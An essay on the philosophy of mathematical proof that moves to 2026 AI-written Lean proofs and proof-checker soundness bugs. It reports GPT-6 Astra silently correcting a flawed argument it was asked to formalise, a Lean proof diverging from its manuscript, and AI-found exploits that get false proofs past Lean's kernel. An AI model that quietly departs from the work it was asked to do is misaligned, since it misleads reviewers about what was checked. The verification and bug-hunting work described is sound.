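In 2004 the philosopher Jody Azzouni proposed a subtler version, the *derivation-indicator view*, in which an ordinary proof indicates one or another mechanically checkable derivation of the theorem from the proof's assumptions. Azzouni did not think that the proof was a sketch or an abbreviation of the derivation. In his view, people read the proof without referring to a derivation, but the proof is valid only if such a derivation exists, and mathematical practice includes the tools for getting from the proof to the derivation.

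Azzouni wanted to explain why mathematicians usually agree about whether a proof is correct, when experts in most other subjects agree less readily. On Azzouni's account, mathematicians agree because the axioms and the logic determine what follows from what, and a mechanical test can check whether a sequence of formulas is a derivation. If ordinary proofs point readers to derivations, then readers have nothing to disagree about except mistakes. The same account explains why theorems last, since a result that follows from its axioms will always follow from them.

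Azzouni set out what such an explanation requires in *What Is Mathematics, Really?*, the opening section of a 2017 essay. Mathematicians need some access to the relevant properties of derivations, and this access has to affect how they judge proofs. Derivations that merely existed in some "Platonic heaven" could not influence anyone's verdict. But mathematicians need not write a derivation, know how to write one, or be aware that they are relying on one.

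Azzouni compared this to the way people talk. Most speech consists of fragments, which listeners understand because they share a context with the speaker. Someone with the right training can turn the fragments into complete grammatical sentences, although many speakers could not. Similarly, specialists' shortcuts and rules of thumb contain information about how to fill in a proof, though the specialists are barely conscious of it. Azzouni even allowed that derivations might be "virtual objects", projections of the way mathematicians think, so accepting his account doesn't require believing in abstract objects.

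Kurt Gödel proved that no mechanically specified, consistent list of axioms yields every truth about the whole numbers, so no single formal system can supply all the derivations that number theorists might need. Azzouni answers this apparent difficulty by saying that number theory, as people practise it over time, corresponds to an open-ended family of axiom systems.

Some critics deny that mathematicians agree as much as Azzouni thinks. British and Continental mathematicians argued loudly about the notation of calculus in the eighteenth century, and intuitionists reject some of the logic that other mathematicians use. The intuitionists are not much of a problem for Azzouni, because both sides can agree about what follows in each logic. De Millo and colleagues would credit the agreement to the social process of explaining, refereeing and using proofs. But historians also have colleagues and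 referees, and they agree much less, so something about mathematical arguments must also contribute to the agreement.

### Proofs that depend on meaning

Yehuda Rav objected that mathematicians reason with the meanings of their terms. In a 1999 paper, he reserved the word "proof" for arguments with an "irreducible semantic content" and contrasted them with derivations, which are arrangements of symbols. Rav thought that formalising a proof removes its meaning and that nobody can recover it from the symbols.

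Brendan Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, gives a good example of the kind of reasoning Rav had in mind. The problem is to show that, for any two potatoes, you can draw a loop on the skin of each so that the two loops have exactly the same size and shape. The proof is to imagine that the potatoes can pass through each other, and to push one partly into the other. The line where the two skins meet is a loop on both. Readers who are convinced by this proof get there by manipulating imaginary potatoes rather than symbols.

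Azzouni replied that derivations have meanings too. In the derivation about the cap function, x stands for an integer and the symbol ≤ for the usual order on integers, and the rules lead from true statements to true statements. A kernel can check the derivation without using any of this, but a person reading it can take the meanings into account.

This answers the charge that derivations are meaningless, but it does not show that the reader of the potato proof draws on one in any way. A formal version would have to define the skin of a potato and exclude positions in which the skins merely touch at a point, but a reader can see the loop without thinking about either. Azzouni's view is better at explaining what would count against the proof. If every attempt to formalise the potato argument failed at the same step, mathematicians would start to doubt the picture.

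### Does a proof have to show that a derivation exists?

Larvor (2016), in *Why the Naïve Derivation Recipe Model Cannot Explain How Mathematicians' Proofs Secure Mathematical Knowledge*, found a problem that has nothing to do with how people think. Suppose Mac Lane was right and an ordinary proof works by convincing readers that someone could write a derivation. Then the job of Andrew Wiles's paper on Fermat's Last Theorem was to establish this claim:

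*There is a formal system in which the formula for Fermat's Last Theorem has a derivation.*

This is also a mathematical claim, so it needs its own proof. If the paper proves it only by pointing to a further derivation, the same question arises about that derivation, and so on without end. But if a mixture of English and algebra is enough to prove the claim, it is hard to see why the paper could not prove Fermat's Last Theorem the same way, without appealing to derivations.

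Larvor mentions a possible defence of Mac Lane, which a referee suggested. The claim that a derivation exists has a simple logical form, known as Σ₁. It asserts that some finite object passes a mechanical test, so producing the object would prove it. Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, is about infinitely many numbers, and no list of examples could prove it. The defence would be that informal reasoning can establish simple existence claims directly, while every other theorem needs a derivation. But Wiles's readers did not have a derivation. Nobody produced a complete one until 2026, so they had to judge from the informal argument that one was possible.

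A better reply is to deny that readers draw any conclusion about derivations. Larvor aimed the argument at Mac Lane's simple version and noted that Azzouni rejects it. Hamami supports this reply by distinguishing how mathematicians judge proofs in practice from the condition that a proof ought to satisfy. A birdwatcher who recognises a robin by its red breast is not drawing a conclusion about its DNA, even if the DNA determines whether the bird is a robin. Similarly, a reader of Wiles's paper can conclude just that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, although the proof's rigour depends on whether a derivation exists.

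That stops the regress, but anyone who takes this view still has to explain why proofs that satisfy expert readers also have derivations. Hamami calls the claim that they do the "conformity thesis".

### One proof, many derivations

The one-line proof about the cap function does not determine the six-step derivation. We could define min(a, b) as the largest number that is no greater than either a or b, and the result would follow without considering two cases. We could also construct the integers differently. Each choice gives a different derivation that fits the same informal proof.

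In *A problem with the dependence of informal proofs on formal proofs* (2015), Fenner Tanswell argued that having many candidate derivations for one informal proof is a serious problem, above all for Azzouni. If an informal proof is correct because of the derivation it indicates, Azzouni has to say which derivation that is. Tanswell called the success of computer formalisation, often cited as evidence for views like Azzouni's, a "false friend" because it reveals how many candidates there are.

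Azzouni replies that a proof can indicate more than one derivation. Its content shows which derivation or derivations it indicates once a reader has filled in the field's unstated knowledge. The logician Jeremy Avigad, who defends the standard view, even sees having several derivations as an advantage, because a proof that people can formalise in many ways is less likely to fail altogether.

If the question is whether a theorem is true, Avigad is right, because one derivation is enough. Tanswell's objection has more force when someone presents a derivation as a check of a particular argument, because then it matters whether the derivation is of the right kind.

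### Azzouni's retreat

Azzouni changed his position because of an objection he raised himself. He wrote in 2009 that he kept being drawn into the view that mathematicians are unconsciously sensitive to "a background of nonexistent formal derivations". Mathematicians observably agree with one another, and their agreement must have causes. But for nearly every theorem, nobody had ever produced a formal derivation, so a derivation could hardly be one of those causes.

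Azzouni gave up the phrase "derivation-indicator" and began to write about *inference packages*. These are bundles of assumptions whose effects a person can explore all at once, without listing the assumptions or even knowing what they are. For example, someone who imagines stretching a loop of string into a new shape takes for granted that the string will not break or pass through itself. Azzouni still thought that a corresponding derivation ultimately justifies a successful proof, but he no longer thought that this correspondence was the main reason mathematicians feel certain.

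By 2017 he was suggesting that people who follow a proof are recognising algorithms, which can operate on diagrams as well as on strings of symbols. Larvor thinks this may rescue the claim about readers, but that if the algorithms do not have to involve sentences, a further argument is needed to connect them with formal logic and set theory.

With this retreat, Azzouni gives up much of the original explanation. On the revised view, mathematicians agree because they have similar minds and similar training, which is close to what Rav might have said. Derivations can still help explain why results that mathematicians agree on so rarely turn out to be false.

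### Translation as compilation

Hamami tried to save the standard view by making "routine translation" precise. He compares it to compiling a program. A programmer can call a long subroutine with one command, which the compiler expands into machine instructions. Mathematicians also pack many steps into a phrase, such as "by induction" or "by the previous lemma". Hamami distinguishes four levels of detail, the lowest of which is a formal proof, and describes a translation from each level to the next. As Larvor explains, "routine" here means that a machine could do the translation, even if a person would find it hard or could not finish it at all.

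The comparison works well for the cap function, but Larvor doubts that it works for mathematics in general. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, notes that mathematicians constantly switch between different ways of looking at an object. For example, they say that matrix multiplication is obviously associative, meaning that (AB)C = A(BC), because matrices represent functions and applying functions one after another is associative. This argument treats a matrix first as a table of numbers and then as a function. Anyone who formalises it has to prove that the switch is legitimate, and Larvor argues that this is a different activity from making the same switch more slowly.

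Hamami could add the switch to the compiler as another rule. But someone first has to notice that mathematicians make the switch and then justify it, which is not routine. Hamami concludes that the standard view survives more of the criticisms than people tend to think. He accepts that this view depends on a particular account of how mathematicians judge proofs, which studies of real judgements could show to be wrong.

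### The odds of getting every step right

Avigad thinks that much of the scepticism about the standard view comes from a puzzle about reliability. Derivations are long, and a single wrong step is enough to ruin one. Suppose a derivation has 1,000 steps, and a person judges each of them correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The probability of judging all of them correctly is

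0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The chance of getting through without a mistake falls to about 14 per cent with 2,000 steps, and to less than 1 per cent with 5,000. The Kepler derivation has billions of steps. To have even a 37 per cent chance of getting through a billion of them without a mistake, a person could misjudge only about one step in a billion on average. An informal proof gives readers far less information than the derivation would, so it seems miraculous that reading one could reliably show them that a flawless derivation exists.

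Avigad answers that informal proofs have features that make them robust. They minimize the information a reader has to check, make errors easy to notice, and often support a claim in more than one way. He lists eight habits of mathematicians that contribute to this robustness.

| Habit | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Reasoning by analogy | Readers can concentrate on the places where a new proof differs from a familiar one |
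| Dividing a proof into parts | Readers can check each lemma separately, and authors can repair one without changing the rest |
| Generalising | A bolder claim is easier to refute if it is wrong |
| Using algebraic abstraction | Readers can apply what they know about familiar structures to new ones |
| Collecting examples | Readers can try out a doubtful step on a case they understand |
| Classifying | Experts notice when a proof leaves out a condition that such a result usually needs |
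| Developing complementary approaches | A second argument may hold if the first has a flaw |
| Visualising | A picture can suggest both why a claim holds and how it might fail |

Redundancy can make a proof much more reliable. If two independent arguments for a lemma each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent. Readers can also correct small slips. If an author writes x where y is obviously meant, an informal proof still convinces people, but a formal derivation with the same slip is invalid. Avigad compares the reader of a proof to someone who has just finished *Pride and Prejudice* and can describe the characters' motives reliably, but has no idea how often the letter "p" occurs.

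Larvor replied in 2022 that the list is excellent but does not support the standard view. All eight habits concern informal proofs, and none involves derivations. They help explain why informal proofs are usually sound, and someone who sides with Rav could accept every one. A century of work on the foundations of mathematics separately showed that sound proofs can also be formalised.

Larvor also thinks Avigad wavers about what an informal proof is. Avigad compares proofs to compressed data, which would make them derivations in a shorter notation. But he also compares them to the plot of a novel, and nobody can recover the text of *Pride and Prejudice* from its plot.

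Larvor admits that Rav's side has a problem, because most of the eight habits would also be good advice for lawyers and historians, who are far less reliable than mathematicians. Avigad can say that mathematicians aim for a much stricter standard, and the critics have yet to agree on an alternative. It seems best to combine the two positions. Formal derivation is a good standard for whether an argument is correct, and the habits explain how people meet it without producing derivations.

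People want more from a proof than correctness in this sense. According to *Epistemic Value of Proof*, a proof can have epistemic value even if nobody could formalise it, and a formalisable proof may have none. Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 1993, had a gap, so nobody could have formalised it as it stood, but it contained most of what he and Taylor needed for the correct one.

### Turning simple texts into derivations

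Much of this dispute concerns what someone could do in principle, and some of it can now be tried on computers. *Interpreting Naproche* (Carl and Koepke, 2014) describes Naproche, a program that automatically turns simple proofs in natural language into derivations. It analyses the language of the text, represents its logical structure, and uses an automatic theorem prover. Some phrases could guide such a program. For example, "Suppose that n is even" introduces an assumption, and everything up to the end of that case depends on it.

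Carl and Koepke report many ways in which parts of a proof text indicate parts of a derivation, and offer the project as support for Azzouni. The project shows that "indicate" can have a precise meaning, at least for simple texts. The support is weaker for research papers, which rely much more on what specialists know and leave unstated. Tanswell's problem can also arise here, because an automatic prover may fill a gap with steps that would never have occurred to the author.

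### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that a solution can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite after a finite time, even if the fluid starts out moving smoothly and any external force on it is smooth. The release consisted of a 166-page manuscript and a Lean proof. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), OpenAI's agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and the formalisation took another 17. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the Lean proof is about 230,000 lines long.

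Scientific American reported that OpenAI said it had certified the proof using Lean, and added that this "all but guarantees its correctness". But there were two proofs, and a kernel had checked only the one in Lean.

In October Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argued that the two proofs do not match. They do not dispute the theorem that Lean checked, and they accept that the Lean code shows it to be correct. Nor do they say that the manuscript contains an error. Their claim is that the Lean proof follows a different argument in places, so that checking it does not show that the argument in the manuscript works. (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one, which is a different complaint.)

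Bastounis and colleagues begin with a bad proof of a true statement, that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the bad factorisation gives −1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the bad argument as a Lean proof. The model quietly corrected the factorisation and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted. Someone who saw only that the formalisation had succeeded might have concluded that the original argument was fine.

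Their first example from the Navier–Stokes proof is a small technical difference between the manuscript and the Lean version. A lemma in the manuscript bounds the solution of an equation involving a function F, along with the solution's first m derivatives, using F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5. Both arguments break F into waves and add up their contributions. The terms of the sum shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency in the manuscript and like the inverse fourth power in Lean, which requires the extra derivative. The difference does not endanger the final theorem, because the functions in question have derivatives of every order and the kernel accepted the theorem with the weaker estimates in place.

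The other example is more serious. The manuscript and the Lean proof both bound a term involving the fluid's pressure, but they use different methods and reach different inequalities. The manuscript relies on a published theorem that the Lean proof does not use. The Lean bound includes an extra quantity, and Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the manuscript's holds only at "almost every" moment, in the technical sense.

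One would expect these differences, given how AI systems produce such proofs. The system starts from a correct formal statement and an informal proof, and keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel confirms that the code proves the statement. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the code follows the informal proof. If the informal proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

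Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They show that deciding whether a text is ambiguous can be harder than the halting problem (predicting whether any given program will eventually stop), which no algorithm can solve. This rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but people can still compare one manuscript with one Lean proof. GPT-6 Astra took little more than three minutes to describe each of the two mismatches, although checking them by hand was slow and delicate.

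OpenAI does not seem to have replied in public. It has a reasonable defence, because it describes the Lean code as formalising the "results presented in" the papers, and code can do that without formalising every argument the papers give for those results. But if the code formalises only the results, the manuscript needs the same scrutiny as any other, as Bastounis and colleagues recommend.

The dispute does not refute Azzouni, because the manuscript may well indicate a derivation other than the one in the Lean files. But the dispute does weaken a popular argument for the standard view, the argument that each successful formalisation shows that another informal proof was formalisable. When an AI system can use any derivation it finds, its success shows only that the theorem has one. This supports Tanswell's remark about false friends.

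It is less clear how closely a formalisation should match the manuscript. If one extra derivative makes a formalisation unfaithful, then hardly any formalisation is faithful, because each one has to settle details that the author left open. It seems reasonable to treat the extra derivative as a variation on the manuscript's argument and the pressure bound as a different argument, but nobody has a general rule for telling a variation from a different argument.

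For a safety proof, the mismatch could do harm. Engineers who change part of the infusion pump might rely on an AI system's readable explanation of the machine-checked proof. That explanation might contain an error or give a reason the proof never uses, and the kernel would still have accepted the proof.

### When the derivation comes first

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis reversed the usual order. People had a complete derivation in Lean, and agreed it was valid, before they had an argument they could read.

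Azzouni's original account cannot explain this agreement, because it concerns people who read ordinary proofs, and here there was almost nothing to read. A simpler explanation is that the derivation exists as a file and a mechanical test determines whether it is valid, so people who run the test should all get the same result. Derivations explain agreement best in cases like this, where nobody has followed an argument. The objection that led Azzouni to retreat does not apply, because nobody has to be sensitive to a derivation that does not exist.

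People can only agree this way if they have the whole file. Alpöge has also proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any external force, using a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. But according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the numerical part of that proof was still unreleased in November 2026, so others could not repeat the entire check.

The agreement is also narrower than the kind Azzouni set out to explain. Mathematicians who accept an ordinary proof usually agree about how it works, including which step is difficult and what else the method might prove. Those who accepted the Riemann proof in its first week agreed only that the theorem was true.

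Readable accounts of the Riemann proof came later, including the 265-page guide. Here a specific derivation exists, so people can check whether the text indicates it. They have to make the comparison themselves, because the kernel has no access to the guide. An AI system could translate the Lean code back into English, but someone would still have to check the translation. A month before Alpöge's release, Bastounis and colleagues warned that mathematicians could accept an incorrect informal proof of the Riemann hypothesis because of a Lean proof that did not match it, and so completely misunderstand why the hypothesis is true.

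The two kinds of agreement also differ in whether people share the same errors. Mathematicians bring different knowledge to a proof and are likely to make different mistakes, so if a hundred of them read it, one may notice what the others have missed. A hundred people who run the same kernel on the same file don't have this protection, because a bug in the kernel will give them all the same wrong result.

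## What has to be trusted when a checker accepts a proof?

Everyone who runs the same kernel on the same file depends on the same *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to mean what people take it to mean. It includes the kernel, the compiler that built it and the computer that runs it. Most of a proof assistant is outside the trusted base, so people can use a proof from an AI system they have no reason to trust. Kernels are small enough for experts to study closely, but in 2026 AI systems found mistakes in them that the experts had missed.

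### From source text to acceptance

Suppose an AI system writes a Lean proof that cap(x) ≤ 100 for every integer x. A program called the *elaborator* reads the proof's text file, fills in details that the text omits, such as which kind of number 100 is, and runs any tactics. The result is a *proof term*, the whole derivation written as a single expression.

Lean treats a statement as a type, like "integer" in a programming language, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The proof about cap is a function that takes an integer x and returns a proof that cap(x) ≤ 100. To check it, the kernel works out the type of every part of the proof, confirms that each function receives input of the type it requires, and checks that the type of the whole proof matches the theorem's statement.

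If the AI system, a tactic or the elaborator makes a mistake, the expression has the wrong type somewhere and the kernel should reject it. In May, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) described a way of verifying cryptographic code in which AI systems write the proofs and Lean's kernel checks every one, "so AI output cannot compromise soundness". Their company, Runtime Verification, says on its website that "a proof accepted by the Lean kernel is a proof, full stop" (*From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*). Both statements are right if the kernel is correct and nothing interferes with it.

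A Lean file can contain programs, which normally run in the same process as the kernel and share its memory, so they can interfere with its checking. The Lean Language Reference therefore distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. For an honest proof, the blue double tick beside the theorem in the editor is enough. The manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends a tool called comparator for them. Comparator exports the proof and checks it in a separate process, where programs in the original file cannot interfere with the check.

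The kernel is itself a C++ program. It depends on a compiler and on a *runtime*, a supporting library that manages memory. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a memory fault in the Lean runtime used by a verified file-compression program. The proofs covered only the program, so they could not reveal the fault.

Some proofs add to what must be trusted. Lean has a command that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code instead of a step-by-step derivation. Accepting such a proof also means trusting the compiler and the library functions that the code calls. Trail of Bits published a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that exploited a fault in the library, not in the kernel. The Rocq forum post *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* warns of plugins that certify a result without producing a proof term, and of libraries whose axioms contradict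 each other when combined.

The processor is the lowest layer that has to be trusted. In *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, a message to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) points out that formal proofs gave no protection against Spectre and Meltdown, because processors did not behave as people's models of them assumed. Those flaws let programs read data that should have been secret. They matter a great deal for a proof that an operating system keeps secrets, but much less for a proof checker, which only has to compute the right answer. A processor that occasionally miscalculates would be a bigger worry for a checker, and people can guard against it by repeating the check on a different kind of machine.

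### Two designs for a small trusted part

About fifty years ago, the computer scientist Robin Milner found a way to stop faulty tactics from producing false theorems. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, recalls that Milner designed the programming language ML for this purpose. ML lets a programmer define an *abstract type*, a kind of data that only a few designated functions can create. In LCF-style proof assistants, named after Milner's system, theorems have an abstract type, and only the functions that implement the logic's rules of inference can create them.

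For example, one function takes the theorem "if A, then B" and the theorem A, and returns the theorem B. If the two inputs do not match, it returns an error. A tactic can call these functions millions of times in any order, but it has no other way to make a theorem. The program can discard the steps as it goes, because a theorem can exist only if the rules produced it. HOL Light and Isabelle use this design.

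Lean and Rocq keep the steps of a proof. They satisfy the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, which requires a proof assistant to produce a complete *proof object* that a small, separate program can check. Lean's proof terms are proof objects. Pollack's advice to recheck a derivation with an independent program depends on having a proof object. In an LCF-style system, a sceptic usually has to rerun the proof with the same kernel and ML compiler. But proof objects can take up an enormous amount of memory.

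Kernels also differ in how much logic they contain. HOL Light has only its ten rules and three axioms. Lean's kernel also handles *inductive types*, which people define by listing the ways to build their members. The natural numbers are an inductive type, because each one is either zero or the successor of another natural number. In a *nested* inductive type, the type being defined appears inside another type. For example, a computer folder contains a list of items that may themselves be folders. Lean's kernel translates nested definitions into a simpler form, which takes a lot of intricate bookkeeping.

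In HOL Light or Isabelle, developers construct inductive types from the basic axioms, outside the kernel, instead of postulating them. The work is tedious, but a mistake in it cannot introduce a contradiction.

Lean's history gives this some support. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper by Mario Carneiro about a checker, reports that Lean had a clean soundness record until version 4. The developers then added nested inductive types, fast arithmetic on large numbers and other features to the kernel, mostly to make it faster, and introduced some soundness bugs. An earlier proof that Lean's logic was sound did not cover the new features, and the redesign made the old external checkers unusable.

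Even a perfect kernel would be worthless if the rules it enforces led to contradictions. There is good evidence that Lean's rules do not. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms. Work by Werner and Carneiro shows that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if set theory is consistent when it includes infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", a kind of very large infinity.

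Two consistent systems can still prove different things. If set theory is consistent, then adding the false axiom "set theory is inconsistent" produces another consistent system, but one that proves a falsehood. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean's logic and the extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. People can express most properties of ordinary programs as such statements, so the logic itself seems to be the smallest concern for safety proofs. The 2026 bugs were in the programs that implement that logic.

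### The bugs of 2026

People working with AI models found seven bugs in the kernel of the Rocq proof assistant. Red Hat's security database (2026) lists a fault in the code Rocq uses to check that recursive functions are certain to stop. Rocq needs this check because a function that calls itself forever could serve as a "proof" of anything, much like a circular argument. The code overlooked some indirect calls, so Rocq could accept a false theorem, and its audit command would report that the proof used no extra assumptions.

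Another entry, OSV's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* (2026), concerns a safety check that users can switch off temporarily. Rocq kept two records of the setting. When the check should have come back on, only one record changed, so Rocq reported the check as on while the kernel kept accepting terms it should have rejected.

In July, Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only with a program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator was not vulnerable.

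Three days later, a bug emerged that did affect comparator. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing had found no exception. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey had written in the programming language Rust.

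On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that is never true and that implies every other statement. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). When Lean's kernel translated certain nested inductive types, it dropped part of the definition before checking it. Nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated bug in a different check. Kumar's file was built so that the old version of nanoda would accept the expression that Lean's kernel never checked.

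Jeremy Chen had reported the bug in Bailey's program, nanoda, and it was fixed, only a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, was also vulnerable, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's and contained the same mistake.

The exploit needed a program that sends a definition straight to the kernel, because the elaborator would have caught the error. Some people therefore suggested restricting what programs in a Lean file can do. De Moura rejected this because an attacker can also write a compiled file directly or alter the computer's memory. The elaborator is outside the trusted base by design, and moving some of the checking there would mean that users had to trust it too.

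Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. The first round led to six fixes. According to the notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, two of the six were for faults not known to affect soundness, and only one was for a fault that could let a false proof past comparator. Nanoda caught all of these faults. It did less well in a second round, in which OpenAI's internal models found three more ways to prove False.

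| Fault | Where it was | Did nanoda accept the bogus proof? |
|---|---|---|
| The Collatz "disproof" | Translation of nested inductive types | Yes, in a week-old version with a different bug |
| Inconsistent answers about equality | The kernel's store of earlier answers | No |
| Statements mistaken for data | The kernel's test for whether something is a statement | Yes |
| Overflowing counter | The runtime underneath the kernel | No |

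The fault involving equality was that the kernel's results could depend on the order of its checks. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, and its test is sound but incomplete, so it sometimes misses a true equality. To save time, the kernel stored earlier results and chained them together. It might fail to confirm that A equals C directly, but succeed after confirming that A equals B and that B equals C. No single result was wrong, but an OpenAI agent used the inconsistency to build two different proofs of False.

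The overflowing counter was an ordinary programming mistake. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory, and a very large count could wrap round to zero, just as 256 becomes 0 in eight bits. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to corrupt the kernel's data. According to the notes for Lean 4.33.1, older versions of an outside arithmetic library also sometimes give wrong results. The standard Linux releases of Lean had included one of these versions.

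All three holes required someone to construct the input deliberately. According to the notes for Lean 4.34.0, they matter for proofs from an untrusted source, not for people who check only their own code. A pump manufacturer whose engineers wrote their own proof in early 2026 is therefore at little risk from them. If an AI system wrote the proof and nobody reviewed it, the manufacturer should check it again with the corrected versions.

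### What the Collatz episode says about second checkers

Five days after Kumar published the disproof, Paulson concluded from it that proof objects are not worth the trouble. People store them so that an independent program can check them, but Paulson knew of no case in which this had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare does not work either. If soundness is the main concern, he recommends HOL Light, the related system HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that he calls "the ultimate".

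De Moura saw the same episode as a partial success. The bogus proof could get past both checkers only because each had a different bug, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. The notes for Lean 4.32.2 recommend keeping both programs current.

In the August hunt, nanoda rejected every exploit from the first round and both of those based on the equality fault, so a second checker can stop a false proof that the official kernel accepts. This largely answers Paulson, although the AI search found the bugs and nanoda checked the exploits only afterwards. But nanoda also accepted the proof that relied on mistaking a statement for data, apparently because nanoda contained the same mistake as the official kernel. De Moura's point about needing two separate faults does not cover that case.

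Paulson's stronger argument for small kernels is that a kernel that does not handle nested inductive types cannot mishandle them. A small kernel would not have helped with the overflowing counter, though, because it also runs on top of a runtime. Comparing the safety records of proof assistants is also hard because people have searched some for bugs much more thoroughly than others. Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and that a "monstrous" one might turn up tomorrow.

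### Checkers with proofs of their own

Joachim Breitner works on Lean at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops it. *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes Breitner's work on Lean's kernel problem in the summer of 2026. Breitner thought the real solution was a checker proved never to accept a false theorem.

Breitner first tried a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. The attempt led to a tool called lean-inductive-models, which builds all of Lean's inductive types out of five basic ones and proves that the results behave correctly. This is what Paulson means by honest toil. The tool caught both exploits based on the equality fault.

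The successful version is called con-leche. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Anthropic's Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory. A model assigns a set to each expression so that every accepted theorem is true. No model can make False true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of False.

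Con-leche is also fast. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof in November, people rushed to check it with con-leche.

The proof about con-leche covers its Lean source code, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make the running program accept something false. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. A tool called Aeneas made it possible to prove in Lean that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. Rust has its own compiler and runtime, and de Moura thinks they are very unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's. Con-ron also depends on some unverified software. Runtime Verification explains that Aeneas relies on the Rust compiler to check that a program uses memory safely and does not prove this itself.

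Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included a command that exports a proof and rechecks it inside a *sandbox*, which limits what the proof's own programs can do to the computer. A "paranoid" setting runs four additional checkers and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption. The checkers are less independent of each other than one would expect from their number.

| Checker | Language | Something it shares | Proof of correctness |
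|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Lean's runtime, with lean4lean and con-leche | None |
| nanoda | Rust | The Rust compiler, with con-ron | None |
| lean4lean | Lean | Much of its design, with the official kernel | In progress |
| con-leche | Lean | Its algorithm, with con-ron | Complete, if set theory is consistent |
| con-ron | Rust | Its algorithm, with con-leche | Shows that it follows con-leche |

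Rechecking very large proofs is still difficult. The Xena post describes an attempt to examine Anthropic's Fermat proof at the company's request. The post's author put the files in a sandbox, in case the AI-written code deleted something, and quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions another Lean project with more than 50 million lines, and admits that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to projects that large.

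### Who checks con-leche?

Con-leche makes it harder for a false theorem to be accepted, despite an apparent circularity. People wanted con-leche because they had found bugs in the official kernel, yet that kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. Someone who relies on the official kernel alone can be misled by a single bug that affects the proof they care about. For con-leche's algorithm to accept a false theorem, the algorithm must contain a mistake and the official kernel must have wrongly accepted the proof that the algorithm is correct.

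The proof about con-leche is also fixed, so even if the official kernel has a hundred undiscovered bugs, they do no harm here unless this one proof triggers them. People can recheck the proof with nanoda, rewrite parts of it, or study it for years, which they could never do for every safety proof that engineers produce. This work benefits everyone who uses con-leche.

Con-leche cannot be used to establish its own correctness, because a checker that accepted every file would also accept a file claiming to prove that checker correct. Even if the programs are perfect, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem sets a limit, because it shows that a consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If Lean's logic, with no extra assumptions, could prove that a checker for the whole of that logic never accepts a proof of False, it could also prove its own consistency.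 By Gödel's theorem, this is possible only if Lean's logic is inconsistent.

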